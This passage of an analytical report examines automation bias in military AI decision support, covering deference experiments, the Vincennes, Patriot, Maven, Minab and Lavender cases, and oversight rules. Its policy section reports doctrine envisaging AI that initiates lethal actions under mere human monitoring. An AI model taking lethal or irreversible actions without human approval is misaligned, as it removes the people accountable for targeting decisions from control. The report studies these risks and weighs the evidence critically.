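The table's second row needs even more caution. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But someone who gives the right answer, learns that the AI agrees and keeps that answer has not rejected its advice. If the 45% includes such rounds, it overstates aversion, and the similarity between the two groups means little. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people may keep an answer out of confidence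 in it rather than distrust of the AI.

The cadets' result rests on only 20 errors, and cadets are not yet serving officers. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and language models became much more familiar in between. Nobody faced real consequences, and cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey whether or not their answers were right. The test covered only errors of commission in identifying whose aircraft it was. Participants did not have to judge what the pilot meant to do.

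### When people cannot check the answer

People deferred to the machine far more when they could not look at the evidence again. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two experiments presented as drone warfare in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

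| | Laboratory (135 participants) | Online (423 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people did worse after the advice than they would have by guessing. This can happen because a person who is usually right has more correct answers to change than wrong ones to fix. Participants deferred even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance mattered little, since participants still reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

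Participants had some reason to defer. They never learned which answers were right, so they had no direct way to discover that the robot was guessing. Those who changed their minds had also been less sure to begin with. In the online experiment, their initial confidence averaged 50 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who held firm.

Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, so their rates are not comparable with the 3.9% and 9.0% from the aircraft test. The rough estimates of 11% and 35% are more comparable, but are still much lower than Holbrook's rates. The most likely reason is that people who took the aircraft test could check the advice. An officer who sees a hostility score for a distant aircraft cannot check it this way, and is more like the people who had to rely on memory.

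*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment from August and September 2024 in which 81 Australian officer cadets had to judge hostile intent. Each cadet controlled a simulated remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, an unknown person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software produces.

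The labels made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored them. The cadets could also see the person for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

This was only a partial success for human judgement. In one set of clips, cadets made the correct decision much less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions, they imply that in the clearer footage cadets were right about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. Most would then have shot a person holding a camera. Correct labels did not noticeably help them.

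Research on more senior officers has mostly measured what they say they would trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. His conjoint experiment varied several features of a hypothetical system at once to see which ones changed the officers' opinions. They trusted AI more in strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he reported that service members questioned the merits of working with such machines in a war against a major power.

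These answers are evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking, but they do not show whether an officer would notice a wrong label. In the aircraft test, opinions of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. But Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a civilian experiment with pictures of faces, in which people who viewed AI positively seemed more likely to be misled.

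### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to correct

Making a machine more accurate usually helps, but it also makes people less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* draws the same conclusion for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines.

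Part of the explanation is that trusting an accurate machine is often sensible. Suppose an officer and a machine each label a track "hostile" or "not hostile", and their errors are independent. If the machine is right with probability *a* and the officer with probability *h*, then when they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*]

For an officer who is right 80% of the time, this gives:

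| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

An officer who always defers to a 99% accurate machine will be right in 96% of disagreements but will catch none of the machine's errors. To do better, the officer needs some way to recognise the 4% of disagreements in which the machine is wrong, such as a camera picture that the software did not use or knowledge of a new enemy tactic.

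A more accurate machine may still be the better choice, even if staff catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a 90% accurate machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels and staff catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. A 99% accurate machine makes only 10 errors, and if staff catch two of those, eight get through. But a planner who assumes that staff will still catch 70% of errors will expect only three to get through. How well staff catch errors depends on how accurate the machine usually is, so the human check is not an independent second sensor.

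An experiment with radiologists shows how quickly trust can build. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists had the image in front of them, unlike the people in the memory test, so being able to check a suggestion does not guarantee that people will check it well.

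*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a related effect in which people look at the information that would expose the error and still miss it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it is generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. An unfamiliar case, such as a tactic that an enemy has saved for the first day of a war, adds a further danger because the machine may keep giving confident answers where its training no longer applies.

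Frequent errors lead people to trust a machine too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect machine is, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and its mistakes stand out. Their wariness is sometimes justified, since an automated aid with a reliability below about 70–75% may leave people worse off than having none.

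One warning system can encourage both habits. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, almost every alarm was false and almost every unflagged track was harmless. Staff would learn to dismiss alarms and to assume unflagged tracks were harmless. They would nearly always be right, but they could miss an attacker whether or not the software flagged it. The aircraft test could not detect misplaced trust in the absence of an alarm, because participants could change their answers only if they received advice.

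### Does training help?

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching about AI may have protected its cadets, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All cadets there learn about working with AI, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the academic year in which they took the test. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. They were also more willing to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested, as well-trained users should be.

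Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt. After they accounted for the difference between cadets and the public, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This doesn't quite contradict the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because the later analysis tested for a steady rise or fall with knowledge and could have missed a rate that rises and then falls. But it leaves open what protected the cadets. Military training in general may have helped, or the academy may select people who are careful and hard to sway.

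Skill at the task is another possible explanation, since the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but two opposite effects may have offset each other. A skilled person is harder to mislead, but also gives more correct first answers that wrong advice can overturn. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as the least experienced, though they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

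Experience in medicine also suggests that a short course on automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to reduce the bias have had little success, including teaching people about it and letting them see the automation fail. An officer who knows that the machine can be wrong still has to work out when it is wrong. Long practice in judging aircraft without a machine's help might therefore help more than a short course, although none of these experiments compared the two.

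Sceptics can also point out how little the tests resemble a headquarters:

- **Pressure.** Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft, but no one's life depended on it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which suggests that difficulty increases reliance. A crew under fire would face much more than a blurred picture and a shorter time limit.
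- **Volume.** The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. This is too short for boredom or fatigue to set in, or for months of correct labels to make checking feel pointless. The Army's hope of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour implies a very different kind of work.
- **Rank.** Participants answered alone and could overrule the machine without having to explain themselves. In a real command, a senior officer may already have accepted its assessment. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could also tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and an officer who obeyed would make the error without being biased at all.

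The optimists are probably right that some people are harder to mislead than others, and that officers need not be as vulnerable as the public. The evidence that training causes the difference is much weaker, and it is weakest for judgements of intent, because the West Point cadets did best on a task where the right answer was visible in the picture.

### A test with serving staff

Researchers would have to assign training at random to find out whether it works. One group of serving officers might get a course on AI and its errors, a second might get extra practice at judging tracks unaided, and a third might get only the usual instruction. All would then work full shifts in a simulator, with radio traffic, interruptions and several tracks to watch at once. A retest six months later would show whether any benefit lasted.

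The machine's accuracy should also vary between groups, for example from 80% to 99%, to measure how much harder errors are to catch when they are rarer. Some errors should be false "hostile" labels and others should be attackers that the machine never flags, so that the study covers errors of both commission and omission. Researchers could measure the effect of rank by telling half the participants that their commander already agrees with the machine. For judgements of intent, the tracks could come from the sealed-order exercises described earlier.

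Researchers would need to record participants' judgments before showing them the machine's label, at least in a random sample of cases. Otherwise they could not tell a person who rejected good advice from one who had been right all along. Another group should work without the machine, because people who miss some of the machine's errors may still do better with it than people working alone.

Such a study would be expensive, mainly because the machine makes so few errors. Researchers need roughly 100 machine errors in each group to estimate, within about ten percentage points, the share that people catch. A 99% accurate machine makes that many in 10,000 labels. If an officer handles 200 tracks in a shift, each group would need 50 shifts, and more if the same few officers worked most of them. Planting extra errors would shorten the study, but it would also lower the machine's accuracy, and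 the officers might start to check it more carefully.

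## What happened when such systems were used in operations

Armed forces have used automated sensing and targeting systems in combat for almost four decades, and inquiries, journalists and monitoring groups have documented some of the failures. In most of them, someone mistook an airliner, a friendly jet or a school for something else and fired at it. The mistake occurred at a different point in each case.

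| Case | What the attackers believed | What was there | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter was descending to attack | A climbing airliner | Identity, then intent |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Missiles were approaching | A British jet and an American one | Identity |
| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | A vehicle near a raid was hostile | Labourers driving home, according to the survivor | Intent, if the survivor is right |
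| Minab, Iran, 2026 | A building belonged to a naval base | A school | Identity |

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, electronic identification and control of the ship's weapons.

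Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reports that the Aegis tapes recorded a steady climb, a speed of about 380 knots and a transponder reply on Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use. The reply was consistent with a civilian flight but did not prove it was one. The crew nevertheless told their captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and speeding up, which the tapes contradict. Aegis did not name the type of aircraft, so the inquiry supports only part of the claim, common in retellings, that the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew ignored it.

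The F-14 label came from an operator who reported a reply on Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The tapes contain no such reply from Flight 655. Fogarty's team thought the operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airport after the airliner had flown on, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In sensor fusion terms, this was an association error by the operator.

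Two checks that might have exposed the mistake also failed. A crew member searched a list of airline schedules but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The crew radioed warnings, but sent most of them on a military distress frequency that airliners do not normally monitor.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read a series of numbers from a small display and work out whether they were rising or falling. Fogarty's team concluded that stress had probably led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. The officers in Liebhaber and Feher's studies also tended to fit data to their expectations. The airliner's track number changed during the encounter, and the network gave the old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Later analysts have suggested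 that someone may have looked up the old number and read out the other aircraft's altitude.

The crew could have believed the aircraft was an F-14 without concluding that it was attacking. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also heard it identified as an F-14 but judged it to be no threat, partly because his ship detected no radar emissions from it and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Rogers had more reason to expect an attack because he was already in a gunfight and had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

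Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended that the main screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The sensors had measured the altitude correctly, but a crew member under fire had to subtract successive readings to tell which way the aircraft was moving, which the computer could have done.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March, it classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radar missile, and an American battery in Kuwait shot the aircraft down, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook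 a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired at it.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic friend-or-foe query, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the air traffic. The criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. Once the software had classified the track as a missile, the crew had no reason to consider intent, because a missile flying towards a battery has no innocent purpose.

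The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the incidents in *Patriot System Performance*. It found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to check would fire too late. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

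About 60 batteries were watching this traffic, so the board estimated that they had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a fatal error rate of one in a million would produce two shootdowns. A test that counted every observation would then show almost no errors, even though two of the eleven targets the system engaged, or 18%, were friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Crews already had the authority to hold fire, but they had no independent view of the target and were not in the habit of doubting the system's label.

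### Maven's capacity and its record

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, starting with computer vision software that labels objects in drone video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System later put those labels on a shared map with other intelligence. According to CSIS, a user can select a detected object, compare the available strike aircraft by distance, fuel and time to arrive, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

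More than 20,000 people reportedly used the system in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to about 80,000, but this estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from Katrina Manson's book about the project. According to Hvylya's summary of an extract, computer vision increased American forces' daily targets from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and language models then raised the figure to 5,000. Hvylya attributes the last figure to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. It is unclear what they counted. Hvylya describes the first increase as a rise in targets hit, whereas GZERO Media (2026) describes 1,000 and 5,000 as the numbers the system could process. CSIS reports a fivefold gain in targeting speed and traces it to one anonymous official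 in the book. These accounts all draw on Manson's reporting, so they do not confirm one another.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, suggests that 5,000 is how many targets can be prepared, not how many are usually attacked. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. Aircraft, missiles and months of planning also determine how much a force can strike.

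If the same staff worked at the capacity of 5,000 targets a day instead of 1,000, they would have only a fifth as much time to check each one. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify is eroding. CSIS, by contrast, writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but it cites no error rates from before and after Maven was introduced.

Public accuracy figures are incomplete. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Manson's report that the first models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a rate of roughly 60% for identifying objects. An average like this could hide large differences between deserts and cities, or between tanks and vans.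 Maven's language models change too. It used Anthropic's Claude in Iran, but after a dispute over limits on Claude's military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

Few individual strikes have been publicly linked to Maven. One took place in October 2019, during a raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book and interviews by the American broadcaster NPR. It reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and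 has not released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in judging its occupants hostile. A detection can still contribute to such an error by drawing attention to a vehicle without giving any evidence of its occupants' intent. The commander then has to decide quickly, during a raid, about a vehicle that nobody had noticed a moment earlier.

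The other public case is a set of American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about particular strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether Maven had labelled the place where he was or, if it had, whether the label was wrong.

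### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to examine more than single strikes. Shabibi reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, and compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after. His article also ran in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

The data come from Airwars' record of alleged American strikes, which goes back to 2007. Airwars compiled it from military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media (The Intercept, 2020). The death counts below are minimums, and the third row is the second divided by the first.

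| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this arithmetic, the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

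The higher rate may partly be due to chance. About 9 of the first 64 strikes harmed civilians, as did at least 31 of the next 153. The difference is six or seven percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so it could easily appear even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance.

Maven may have contributed to that increase, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules for strikes had also changed earlier in 2017, when the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, a target then no longer had to pose a threat to the United States, since membership of the armed group Al Shabaab was enough, and attacks needed less vetting by other agencies. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Intercept version,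 adds that the previous rules had required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors.

The new rules allowed forces to attack someone because of who he was, regardless of what he was about to do. They could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one even if the software had not changed. Several months of the looser rules came before Maven, so a month-by-month comparison might help separate the two effects. It would be better to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and districts. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which, according to the article, makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

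The data support the study's more careful claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, so the burden of proof is on advocates who claim that AI makes targeting more precise. But the data do not show that Maven increased harm either, though the headlines about rising deaths may lead readers to assume that it did.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five.

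### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as part of a naval facility. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

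The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most public information comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times published both of Bloomberg's main accounts. The June account, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), explains why the label remained in place. An analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without correcting the entry.

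The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. Its replacement is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. In Iran, American forces struck over 1,000 targets in one day.

The September account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. It says that after the wrong entry reached Maven, the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

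Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. The reason for this expectation is unclear. If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the software had checked the data. This resembles the error of omission that psychologists have studied, except that the software may never have been intended to detect the problem.

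Palantir replied that neither the data in its software nor the task of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract terms. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, but nobody has shown that it would have flagged the school.

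Human reviewers had several chances to find the error, because analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally examine a target before an attack. The New Indian Express, retelling Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. The reviews were much less independent than one might expect from their number, because the reviewers all started from the same faulty entry.

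American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional step in which officials check the intelligence behind a target and look at new imagery and disagreements. According to the June account, Central Command did vet targets before the attack on Iran, so either it did not vet the school or its vetting did not identify the site as a school.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised concerns. But the team's work included mapping the civilians around a target, so it might have assessed the site without starting from the military label.

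Other officials blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign argued that the site probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because software can compare old and new images and an internet search would have found the school.

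This argument explains where the error came from, but it does not excuse how the military used Maven. Albergotti's report appeared in March, six months before the officials described staff who relied on the software to catch stale data. Both accounts can be true, since people created the false record and failed to correct it, and the software then helped them act on it faster. In November, O'Connor reported that former officials took a similar view. They said the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

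The September account gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. The June account gives an estimate of nearly 200, including 120 children. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths in March. "More than 150" and "at least 168" are compatible, but "nearly 200" is hard to reconcile with either unless it includes deaths that the others left out.

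In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding also covered a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. On Minab, the mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

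The error at Minab was one of identification, since nobody had to judge whether the people in the building were about to attack. Attribution was disputed only in public. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, but President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. Better sensors cannot settle such a dispute if the government holding the evidence does not release it.

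### Lavender

Israel used a system called Lavender to identify individual suspects in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample and found that about 10% of the labels were wrong. They also said that early in the war, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

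If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking each person's sex could remove women from the list but could not distinguish a male militant from a male civilian with a similar name or pattern of phone calls.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about how the output was used, because a score could be one item in a long investigation or almost the whole case for a strike. Outsiders cannot establish how often each happened without the records of individual decisions.

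### How much of the blame belongs to the software?

Better data would have helped in only some of these cases. A current database entry would probably have kept the school off the target list. The Vincennes's systems already had the correct altitude, but the crew needed a display that made it obvious. The Patriot crews needed evidence from outside their own battery. Buying more sensors would leave at least one of these problems in place.

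When a system produces targets faster from the same data, it also produces more wrong ones. Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date. A list of 100 targets will contain one wrong entry on average, and a list of 1,000 will contain ten. If reviewers catch half the errors on the shorter list, they must catch 95% on the longer one to keep the expected number of wrong strikes the same. Unless the headquarters adds staff in proportion, they will also have less time for each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

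The officials' account of Minab suggests that the time Maven saved was used for a larger attack on a shorter deadline rather than for checking. That was a choice about how to use the software, and another commander could choose differently.

People trusted different sources in each case. The Patriot crews trusted their software's classification, as they had been trained to. The Vincennes crew trusted a colleague's report of an F-14 over the data Aegis was recording. At Minab, staff seem to have trusted an old database entry, and some also trusted a software check that may not have existed. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI would not have corrected two of the beliefs that led to Minab: that the entry was current, and that earlier reviewers had confirmed it.

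No one has yet proven how much AI contributed to the outcome in the cases that involve Maven. Outdated records can lead to disaster without AI, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the false entry for the school was already years old when Maven processed it. However, CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 strikes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. If so, a slower process might have produced a shorter list without the school, or left more time for someone to look at a recent picture. But the site might have stayed near the top of any list, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority.

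The public record is also more likely to include harm than harm avoided. Reporters and investigators look into strikes that kill children, but the public may never learn that an officer cancelled a strike because Maven displayed a nearby clinic. Counting known disasters therefore cannot show whether Maven prevents more harm than it causes.

None of the cases clearly shows a commander firing because software had estimated an opponent's intent. In the nearest documented errors, people misjudged intent. Before a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, American analysts watched a white car for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an attack. He worked for an aid organisation, and the containers he had been loading held water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, and seven of the dead were children.

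## Can human oversight be made to work?

The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to hold fire, and the staff who reviewed the building in Minab could have taken it off the target list. Neither group did so, because they saw no reason to doubt what their systems showed them. People with a veto therefore also need time, independent evidence and a habit of checking. Few of the rules in force in late 2026 require any of these for software that only gives advice.

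### Directive 3000.09: weapons and advice

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It binds only the US armed forces and covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Senior officials must review such a weapon before anyone develops or deploys it, unless it is exempt, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

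One exemption from review covers systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. Aegis and Patriot would probably qualify when they fire automatically. The public cannot check how the reviews work, because the Pentagon does not discuss which weapons it has reviewed.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the software in them that finds and tracks those targets. But Maven is not a weapon. It proposes a target, a person approves it, and an aircraft with no autonomy may drop the bomb. An algorithm that recognises tanks must therefore pass the directive's tests if engineers build it into a missile, but may not have to if it runs on a headquarters server and recommends targets to an officer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* complains more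 broadly that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 version does require AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, but these are general.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due on 3 September. No new version had become public by late November. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for how they use AI and calls for "controllable" systems, which it defines as ones that can be monitored and corrected when necessary. A system would meet that definition if an officer could watch it fire and then switch it off, even if the officer had not approved the shot.

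The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April without an announcement, points the same way. NDTV reports that a chapter on the future foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them now. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same reporting. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply is compatible with the chapter, which describes what may replace current practice.

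### International rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It also relies on training, which has done little to reduce automation bias in medicine.

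Negotiations on binding rules have focused on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the group settled on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Under earlier drafts, weapons that select and engage targets on their own would be subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to limits on their types of target and on where and how long they could operate.

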